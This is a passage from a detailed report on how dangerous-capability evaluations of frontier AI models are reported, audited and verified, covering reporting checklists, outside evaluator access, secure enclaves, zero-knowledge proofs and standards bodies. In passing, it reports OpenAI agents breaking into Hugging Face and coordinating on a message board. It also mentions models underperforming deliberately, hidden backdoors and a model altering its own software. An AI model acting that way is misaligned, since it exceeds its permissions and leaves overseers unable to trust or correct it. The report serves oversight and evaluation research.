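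| What they saw | Two pre-release versions of the model, with the biological content filter off | Whether they examined the right thing |
| How long they had | Access from 2 to 9 April 2026, with about 22 hours of expert conversations | Whether they could have found a problem |
| Restrictions and gaps | No systematic attempt to bypass safeguards; frequent refusals limited one group of tasks | Which dangers remain unexamined |
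| What they concluded | The model usually steered risky questions towards safer answers, but its possible help to experts remained a critical concern | Whether the findings support the developer's claim |

SecureBio's summary does not mention who paid for the assessment or whether OpenAI could change the text before publication. An attestation should cover both, because a developer that can edit the text can make an unfavorable conclusion favorable.

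An outside review must cover the details that the developer withheld. SecureBio ran its own tests, so its assessment is good evidence about GPT-5.5 but cannot show that OpenAI marked its own private tests correctly. A reviewer would need to see OpenAI's questions, answers and marking to check that.

An empty attestation might read: "Leading independent experts reviewed our biological testing and support our approach." The experts are unnamed, so nobody can ask them about their review. They might have spent a month with the hidden questions or an hour with a slide presentation. "Support our approach" could mean that they approved the plan without seeing the results. The developer also wrote the summary, and may have left out any reservations the reviewers expressed.

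One of STREAM's examples has some of these faults. In it, a fictional developer reports that six US government biosecurity experts examined its methods "in detail" and confirmed its risk rating. The example omits the experts' agency, the length of the review and the material they saw. It appears under a different criterion and was not meant as a model attestation, but a developer could easily copy it as one.

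### The model reports of spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (October 2025) compares the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Three of STREAM's authors made the comparison, choosing reports that were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their disagreements with the third. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team sent its judgements to the companies for comment before finishing.

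| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria do not apply to every test. The comparison uses at most 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because it merges alternatives, such as the criteria for human and AI markers.

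Developers could improve a lot by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. For example, all three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were hard to interpret because Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. This showed that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When the analysts added published human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. However, people took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favours the model.

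The o3 report shows how a detail as small as the answer format can change a conclusion. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a version that requires selecting every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report, but it could have warned that the format might limit the scores.

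None of the three reports satisfied the other seven criteria even partly. The analysts highlighted three omissions:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One redacted example would have answered this with little risk of contamination.
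- **Full elicitation details.** Developers may have feared helping attackers or competitors. The analysts recommend publishing what they safely can and having an independent party attest to the rest.
- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how the results would combine to raise the risk rating.

The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are not evidence that anyone ignored it. The graders also wrote the criteria, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. The findings about specific omissions are more reliable than the total scores, because anyone can check whether a report contains an example question.

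### Reports and reporting standards in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the model reports of 2026, so it is unclear whether scores have risen. In 2025 the analysts had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but the three reports they compared came from a period of about ten weeks and could not show a trend.

SecureBio's assessment suggests how detailed a report can now be. It gives refusal rates for each test, compares the model with human experts and describes failures that the scores would not reveal. Its score for GPT-5.5 on 322 virology questions, 52.0% ± 0.3% from at least ten runs, needs careful reading. Such a narrow range can only describe variation between runs on the same questions. A margin that covered performance on other, similar questions would be about five points. Because the assessment is a separate document, OpenAI would get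 no credit for it under STREAM's rules unless OpenAI repeated the information in its own model report.

Some developers include the caveats STREAM calls for. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that it built a set of disallowed-content tests from difficult cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. This helps readers interpret those tests, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI reports its chemical and biological tests.

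*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a monitoring tool that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and reports systematic gaps in what testers disclose across AI testing in general. The EvalEval Coalition, which built the tool, treats each undisclosed detail as a claim the publisher chose not to make, but a missing detail may equally be an oversight. In a dual-use report, labelled redactions would let readers distinguish deliberate omissions from oversights.

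Version 1 still appears to be the latest edition of STREAM, and there seems to be no edition for cyber tests. McCaslin and colleagues expected an extension to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward. Many criteria would carry over unchanged, including those on model versions, runs and attestations. A cyber edition would also need to cover details such as whether the model had internet access, whether the target software had known flaws, and how often faults in the test computers stopped the model from finishing. Testers reporting on hacking tasks can add these to the existing template.

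Studies of uplift, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, are also outside STREAM's formal scope. An appendix offers provisional advice based on interviews with researchers who have run such studies. Developers should report how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them and how they kept the comparison group from using AI. Keeping that group from using AI is difficult because participants can use a commercial chatbot at home and search engines now include AI answers. If many people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the study will understate the danger.

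Other groups have written standards for other kinds of documents. For instance, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* covers reports on the risks of models that developers use internally.

### A specimen report

Suppose the developer in the fictional laboratory benchmark publishes a half-page report. The labels R1 to R4 mark what it withholds.

| Part | Useful report | Poor report |
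|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tests whether the model could help a person with basic training get past failed laboratory steps. Does not test hands-on skill. | Tests biological risk. |
| Questions | Version 1.0.0: 200 hidden short-answer questions, 40 on each of five topics [R1, R2]. One practice question appears in full; the practice set is slightly easier. | An expert-level private benchmark. |
| Marking | Two biologists marked each answer without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. A third settled 14 disagreements. | Experts marked the answers. |
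| Model and elicitation | The released version, with filters off. Two engineers spent 60 hours on prompts [R3]. The model could search offline papers and chose one of ten drafts [R4]. | We used advanced elicitation. |
| Result | 130 of 200, or 65% (58–72% for similar questions). Other runs: 127 and 134. One topic exceeded its 85% limit. Six refusals, counted as wrong. | The model scored 65%. |
| With filters on | 148 refusals and 36 correct answers. | Our safeguards are robust. |
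| Comparison | Twelve experienced technicians averaged 80%, and 15 first-year students averaged 30%. | Below expert level. |
| Conclusion | The thresholds, registered before the test, required more testing if the total reached 80% or any topic exceeded 85%. One topic did, so the filters stay on while a laboratory study takes place. | The model poses no significant risk, so we are releasing it. |
| Review | Staff had 12 working days to study the results. One of six wanted to delay the release. | Details withheld for safety. |

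The useful report ends with a key to its redactions.

| Label | What the developer withheld | Reason | What the outside reviewer saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Names of the five topics | Misuse: they would show attackers where to look | All five |
| R2 | Hidden questions, answer key and the model's answers | Misuse; the questions and key also risk contamination | 20 questions chosen by public lottery, with their keys and the model's answers |
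| R3 | Elicitation prompts | Misuse: they may work on other models | All prompts |
| R4 | Software that chooses among the ten drafts | Commercial: the developer also uses it in a product | All the code |

It also prints a statement from an imaginary National Testing Institute:

> From 3 to 11 June, two biologists and a software engineer from the Institute examined all of R1, R3 and R4, and 20 of the 200 questions in R2. They found one ambiguous answer key and no marking errors. They consider the elicitation competent but think more time might have raised the score. They did not test the filters or see the training data. The Institute paid for the review. The developer could correct factual errors but not change this statement.

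Every sentence in the poor report could be true. The model did score 65%, which is below the technicians' average of 80%. But readers would not learn that one topic had crossed its limit, or that the developer had decided in advance that crossing it would require more testing. "Details withheld for safety" is also misleading, because at least one was withheld for commercial reasons.

Under STREAM, the poor report would earn perhaps one point out of 23: half a point for giving the score and half for connecting a conclusion to a decision. The useful report would do far better but would not get full marks, because it does not explain how the developer recruited and paid the technicians and it makes no forecast. A real report should include both, since they would take only a few more sentences.

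### Whether checklists reward paperwork

The useful report takes more work, and some critics doubt that such work improves safety. Marks (2026), drawing on a career in technology risk assessment, observes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. A developer could likewise carefully fill in STREAM's template for a test that misses the main danger. Some of STREAM's requirements apply only where relevant, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has skipped one.

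Marks was writing about a draft that takes a different approach, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026). It appeared in August and was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment, in which an organisation sets its own objectives, decides what to measure, takes the measurements and questions what the results mean. According to Marks, the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, and it warns of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that becomes a target may stop being a good measure.

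The draft is mainly a guide to planning an assessment. NIST invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, but its announcement sets out no required contents for those reports. That flexibility makes sense for a framework meant to cover every kind of AI system, but it would be a weakness in a reporting rule for dangerous capabilities, because a developer free to choose what to disclose might leave out the least flattering details. A team could use NIST's method to choose its tests and STREAM to report them.

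Marks suggests asking what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test. STREAM's criteria cover most of this, but none requires developers to list the dangers they left untested, and they should do so. For a government, knowing that the tests in the specimen report did not cover hands-on skill may be more useful than having a more precise score.

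McCaslin and colleagues anticipated the objection about paperwork. They removed criteria whose value to readers was unclear and replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, an assessor can ask whether a report states the question-writers' experience, rather than whether it describes how the makers developed the test. A vague answer then gets little credit, and a false one is easier to expose because it makes a definite claim.

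The o3 report offers some support for this reply. OpenAI's seemingly routine note that it had used the single-answer format allowed outsiders to work out why o3 and o1 had the same score. There is still no good evidence that STREAM itself improves reports, since the only published comparison covers reports written before STREAM existed. Someone would need to score the same developers' later reports and check whether the added details helped outsiders find errors.

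Attesting bodies could also discourage developers from filing empty paperwork by checking a few randomly chosen entries, such as the number of runs or the hours spent on prompts, against the test logs.

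## Letting outsiders check what the public cannot see

Spot checks like these require an outside evaluator to see what the developer normally keeps private. The evaluator usually has secrets too, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats as a problem of mutual privacy. The developer protects its model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and the evaluator keeps its test questions hidden. They can arrange a check in four ways.

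| Arrangement | What the evaluator reveals | What the developer reveals | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends its test to the developer | Every question, and the key if the developer does the marking | Answers, or only a score | The developer, to run the named model and not keep the questions |
| The developer gives the evaluator access to the model | Every question, unless the evaluator has its own copy of the weights | Answers, and sometimes the model's inner workings | The evaluator, to test well; the developer, to supply the right model |
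| A reviewer inspects stored records | Little, apart from what it asks to see | Logs, transcripts and internal documents | The developer, to hand over everything relevant; the reviewer, to read it properly |
| Both sides use protected computation | Part of its code | Part of its code | The chip maker, the owner of the computer and whoever checked the software |

An evaluator who tests an unreleased model through the developer's online service has to send the developer every question. Developers often promise in a contract not to log the questions, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that some could still end up in training data by accident. An evaluator with a copy of the weights could keep the questions private, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received readable frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

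### Levels of access

Access can be shallow or deep, regardless of who owns the computer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three depths.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The model can do at least what the evaluator saw it do | The evaluator may not find the right prompt |
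| Grey box | Also see how likely each word was, view some internal values and train the model further on its own data | A better estimate of the most the model can do | The evaluator could work out parts of the design, such as the model's size |
| White box | See and change all the internal values, and choose how further training works | The best available evidence about hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance | The evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model |

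Word probabilities help evaluators find rare successes. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a dangerous question once in 500 attempts. An evaluator who asks 20 times has a 96% chance of never seeing it (0.998²⁰), but would see the 0.2% probability immediately if given access to the word probabilities. This works less well for long answers, which have many correct wordings.

White-box methods have found harmful behaviour in open-weight models that ordinary questioning missed. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model. Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights to use these methods, because they can work through a restricted service or on the developer's premises.

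Evaluators also need information about the model. Charnock and colleagues combine the two in three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, such as the topics excluded from the training data. It might suit a minor update.
- AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and details of the training data. It might suit a release decision that depends on the results.

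At the minimum level, outside testers can receive very little information. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At AL3, METR could have read those results.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of that requirement. Some companies have already let outsiders see a model's word probabilities or train it on data the outsiders supply. The researchers think companies could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. They also warn that one kind of access cannot replace another. For example, a full list of the training data will not help a black-box evaluator find a backdoor,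 a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

Even with white-box access, an evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer has quietly swapped the model for a weaker one. Brundage and colleagues therefore rate audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can mainly judge one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible.

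### Inspecting stored records

Reviewers can answer some questions only from records. In August 2026, METR published a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. Testing the model again could not have shown what the agents had written to one another.

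The review could not explain how the behaviour had arisen during training, because the agreed scope excluded that question. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine training records too. It argues that a dangerous tendency may appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is the one everybody tests.

The main weakness of a record review is that the developer supplies the records. A reviewer with 1,300 transcripts cannot tell from them whether others are missing. If the developer publishes a hash commitment to its logs as it writes them, the reviewer can at least detect later changes.

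### What a review agreement should say

The two sides should agree on terms before the test, while neither knows which terms will suit its interests.

Outside evaluators first need enough time. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer review, the developer may keep changing the model, so the agreement should fix the version under test and let the evaluator repeat part of the work on the released one. It should also require that the tested version remain available afterwards so that another team can rerun the test.

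Evaluators need a version of the model without refusal training and permission to switch off its filters. They also need the version that customers will use. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do after getting past them, and testing the customer version shows how hard the safeguards are to get past. An evaluator could misuse the unrestricted model, so the developer can give each person an account that expires automatically and log what they do with it.

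The evaluator's freedom to publish is probably the hardest term to negotiate. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use private information. They would let the developer correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An agreement could give the developer ten working days to point out errors and hazardous details. The evaluator could then publish. The evaluator should always be free to disclose that the review took place and what the developer put off limits. The developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, can receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one.

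The agreement also has to cover any dangerous answers the test produces. It should specify who may read them, where the evaluator will store them and when it will delete them. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the most hazardous records only to evaluators with strong security. Naming a government contact would also be sensible, in case the evaluator finds something too urgent to wait for the report.

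Auditors and AI companies should disclose their financial ties. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move between the two, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but, according to MINT Research, accepts credits for using models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. The credits may be necessary for testing, but readers should know about them.

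### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs code on data its operator cannot read, and can prove which code ran. Trask and colleagues describe the process, which takes six steps:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
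2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The owner of the computer sees only scrambled data.
3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The chip signs the list of hashes.
4. Each user sends the enclave a random number, which comes back inside the signed list and shows that the list is new. The user compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
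5. If they match, the user sends its secret data through an encrypted channel. The signed list includes the key for that channel, so the user knows the data will reach the right enclave.
6. The enclave runs the agreed program, releases the result and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

Engineers call the signed list an attestation, but unlike the attestations in model reports, it contains no expert judgement and only identifies the software. Unless someone can read the source code, rebuild the software and get the same hash, users know only that some fixed program is running.

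These steps protect one user from the owner of the computer. In a double-blind test, the developer and the evaluator also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both millionaires can read a short program that compares two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Once the enclave proves that it is running this program, they can safely enter their balances.

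An AI test is harder because the developer also wants to hide some of the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide some of its marking code. Each side can show its code with those parts blacked out. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding arrays of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave. This lets the evaluator approve code that it cannot fully read.

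Before the test, the two sides can exchange fake versions of the model and the questions so they can make their code work together. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve, and they also choose who receives the result.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model this way. The model was the fastest and cheapest of its family and had been on general release for about a year. AVERI used AILuminate prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

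The tests ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, handled the submission and approval of code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

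The participants published neither a score nor the number of prompts. AVERI decrypted and marked the answers from its own test, then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can run such a test, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is. Even if AVERI had published a score, readers would have had to trust its staff, who marked the answers themselves.

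The technical report puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's earlier measurements, not from the pilot. Looking inside a model seems to add more overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reports an overhead of 33–38% when the policy group Pour Demain tried tools for studying a model's internal values.

Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing, but they don't give the hours. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives times for a smaller trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tested the same approach with OpenMined. They used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone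 on a call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Real secrets would presumably have required a longer discussion.

The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but it fell short of the full design in three ways:

- Gemini needed some of Google's private code, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
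- The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the list of hashes.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave. The chip's encryption should keep out the cloud's owner, even when that owner is also the developer, but the evaluators relied partly on Google to confirm that the protection was working. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is probably true, but more definite than the technical report justifies. The 2024 trial was better in this respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the verification services. A future test could use another company's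 cloud and an independent verifier.

### What an enclave does not show

An enclave would run a test just as reliably if the answer key were wrong, so someone still has to check that the questions measure the claimed skill. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that the benchmark's owner publish a hash commitment and show the questions to an auditor. The enclave can then confirm that the test uses the questions the auditor approved.

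The pilot also does not show that the tested model was the one Google's customers use. Google supplied the weights, and the technical report describes no comparison with the public service. A deployed product may also have filters that a test of the weights leaves out. An evaluator could send the same harmless practice questions to both versions, and very different scores would suggest that the versions differ. Similar scores would be only weak evidence that they are the same, because two versions can score alike on easy questions and differ on dangerous ones.

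The hardware may have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which tested benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves, lists several known kinds of attack on such systems, including side-channel attacks, which infer secret data from clues such as how long a calculation takes. If a chip's secret numbers leak, an attacker can forge its signatures. Users also have to trust the chip maker's private low-level software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the chip maker and the cloud company collude against the user.

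Larger models are another problem because they don't fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, which would take 25 chips like the one in the pilot. The 2024 trial's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is a test across many chips.

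When evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, hiding their prompts from the developer removes a safeguard, because the developer cannot notice if an evaluator uses an unrestricted model to plan an attack. The two sides could ask a third party, such as a government institute, to hold encrypted logs of the prompts and open them only if there is good reason to suspect misuse.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of advanced hacking ability, because if a model altered its own software, the hashes would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the hashes describe each layer as it loads, so they would not necessarily reveal a later change. Anyone relying on this safeguard would need to monitor the software while it runs.

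### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm a calculation while hiding its inputs, and they do not depend on a trusted chip. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a benchmark with public problems and private answers. The developer publishes a proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer.

One kind of problem in *P4Bench* is the discrete logarithm. A tiny example is to find x such that 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3⁴ = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. Someone who knows this can prove it without revealing x:

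1. The prover chooses a secret random number r from 0 to 15, in this case 9, and publishes the remainder of 3⁹, which is 14.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either r or r + x.
3. If the checker asks for r, the prover reveals 9, and the checker confirms that 3⁹ leaves 14.
4. If the checker asks for r + x, the prover reveals 13. The checker confirms that 3¹³ leaves the same remainder as 14 × 13, which is 12.

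Sums above 15 start again from zero, so someone who doesn't know r can learn nothing about x from 13. A cheat can prepare a valid reply to one of the two requests but not both, so has a 50% chance of passing each round. After 20 rounds with a new r each time, the cheat's chance of passing them all is less than one in a million. Anyone could solve this example by trial and error, so a real test needs much larger numbers.

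*P4Bench* uses a more general kind of proof, called a zk-SNARK, which puts the evidence in a short file that can be checked without any back-and-forth between the prover and the checker. Its other problems ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Zhao and colleagues report that the benchmark could distinguish leading models by ability, and that making and checking the proofs was practical.

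The proofs are practical partly because they cover only the answer, so they do not show that the model found it. The developer could have got it from ordinary software or a human expert, or after a thousand attempts. A developer that wants a low score can also leave out correct answers, as it could with a hashmark. The method is good for testing mathematical reasoning but poor for testing most dangerous capabilities, because it needs answers that a program can check exactly, which rules out most laboratory advice. Its public questions may also be an attention hazard.

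A proof of the whole score would be much more useful, because it could show that a particular model, identified by a hash, answered a sealed set of questions and got 130 right. But the proof would have to cover every step of the model's calculation. The specification for the fictional benchmark allows up to 40 million tokens in one run (200 questions × 10 drafts × 20,000 tokens). A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ multiplications in a run of that length.

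Current systems are far from this scale. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model's calculation into layers and proves each one separately. The proofs for 12 layers total about 83 kilobytes, small enough to share easily. But the paper measures proofs only for small parts of a model and estimates the performance for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The company running the model still sees the prompts, so the method would not keep an evaluator's questions hidden from it.

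Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. The paper proposes proving chosen properties of the finished model instead, and its prototype measures the main operations such a proof would need.

### Which claims each arrangement can support

If the fictional model scores 130 out of 200, the strongest claim anyone can honestly make about that score depends on how the outsider checked it. The *P4Bench* row is based on a different test, with public problems and exact answers.

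| Arrangement | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends its test to the developer | "The developer reports that its model scored 130 on our questions." | Which model answered, and whether the developer kept the questions |
| Black-box access | "We got 130 correct answers from the model we were given." | Whether better prompts would get more |
| Grey-box or white-box access | "Further training and a look inside the model did not reveal much more ability." | Abilities that current methods cannot detect |
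| Inspection of stored records | "The records we saw support the published score of 130." | Whether any records are missing |
| Secure enclave | "The approved software put our questions to the weights the developer supplied, and the developer could not read them." | Whether the questions are good, the public uses the same model and the hardware is secure |
| Zero-knowledge proof of answers, as in *P4Bench* | "The developer has correct answers to these public problems." | Whether the model found them, and in how many attempts |
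| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole score, not yet practical for large models | "The model with this hash scored 130 on the questions with that hash." | Whether the questions are good and the public uses the same model |

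## Who writes the standards and keeps them current

An enclave can prove that a test followed its specification, but someone still has to write the specification and revise it as models improve. Six kinds of organisation now write such rules. The most formal is the partnership between ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations whose joint committee on AI is SC 42.

| Organisation | Who takes part | Who decides on the text | Who can read it | Power |
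|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers, with some outside experts | The Forum | Anyone | Its members control the models |
| MLCommons working groups | Companies, universities and volunteers | MLCommons | Anyone, apart from hidden prompts | It can grade named systems in public |
| Academic and nonprofit authors, such as STREAM's | Anyone the authors consult | The authors | Anyone | Persuasion |
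| NIST, including its AI centre, CAISI | Government staff; anyone may comment | NIST | Anyone | Its guidance is voluntary, but it also runs tests |
| International Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | The members | Anyone | Several members test models before release |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Member countries, by vote | Anyone who buys a copy | Laws and contracts can cite its standards |

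The groups with the best access to models tend to have the narrowest membership. Only governments belong to the International Network. It did invite companies and civil society groups to its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). ISO/IEC has the widest membership and is the slowest. AI developers have no vote there, though their staff can join a national delegation.

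Countries compete to lead this work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists an American chair and a manager from the American standards body. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reports that China and other countries have drafted a standard on the risks of generative AI, and a related headline credits China with leading 78 international AI standards. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes.

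### The progress of ISO/IEC 42119-8

The ISO/IEC project closest to this subject is 42119-8, on testing AI systems that take and produce text. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced on 20 April 2026 that Singapore had "put forward a new international standard" (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The announcement coincided with an SC 42 meeting in Singapore that was expected to draw more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts.

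The project was already well under way by then:

- On 10 June 2025 it was at stage 10.60, the close of voting on a new proposal, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the Serbian standards institute's record.
- On 12 September 2025 the project began, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the German record. SC 42 shares the work with the committee on software engineering.
- In June 2026 ISO listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the start of drafting.
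- By October 2026 MLCommons had joined other experts in submitting a contribution on responsible disclosure.

It does not appear to have reached a later stage. The members still have to review a draft and vote on it. For Part 2 of the same series, ISO (2025) ran the final vote from 9 June to 4 August 2025 and published the document in November, so these last steps alone could take about five months. The result will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, rather than a full international standard.

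The proposed standard, described in a proposal that BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* reproduces in full, would provide definitions, guidance on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and advice on documentation. The proposal cites the joint tests by AI institutes as a model. But it rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, so a test with 24 prompts on each hazard and a test with 200 could both comply. Its goal is "consistent and reproducible" assessments, but it doesn't mention what testers should do when the materials are too dangerous to share.

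The contribution on disclosure could fill this gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* mentions the contribution and says more will follow, but does not state its recommendations or whether the drafting group accepted it. At a minimum, the standard should let testers meet a reproducibility requirement by giving withheld material to an approved checker. Otherwise, a team with hazardous questions would have to publish them or fail to comply.

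### Proposals, objections and costs

Anyone can suggest a change to an ISO/IEC standard, usually through a national standards body. Britain's BSI, for example, put the 42119-8 proposal online with a comment form. MLCommons offers a less formal route through its own working groups, whose benchmarks and documents feed into the ISO work. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* told volunteers they needed no previous experience or education to join. MLCommons also repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", which puts small charities at a disadvantage because they can rarely spare someone for a year of meetings.

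SC 42 keeps a public record of some objections. In April 2024, another committee proposed a standard on testing machine-learning systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) formally objected that the proposal overlapped with a document already in progress, and asked that any missing material go to the joint working group that now handles 42119-8. But the resolutions contain little about disagreements between individual experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records every decision as unanimous unless otherwise noted, and most arguments take place earlier, in the working groups.

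NIST takes written comments from anyone and can revise a draft more than once. For example, CDT and Data & Society (2024), two American nonprofits, commented on its first draft about the misuse of dual-use models, and four months later NIST published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). A new draft does not by itself show which comments changed it. ISO committees list each comment beside their response in a table. Benchmark makers could publish a similar table, with hazardous details removed, so that people can see why their objections were rejected.

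Participants mostly pay for their own time and travel, which favours governments and large companies. Readers also pay for ISO documents, and Part 2 of the series costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks in standards helps start-ups avoid licence fees, but a start-up would still have to buy the standard that cites them. Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum and taxpayers fund NIST, so their documents are free. A community that wants independent members should budget for their time and list its funders in the standard.

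### Decisions about material that most members cannot see

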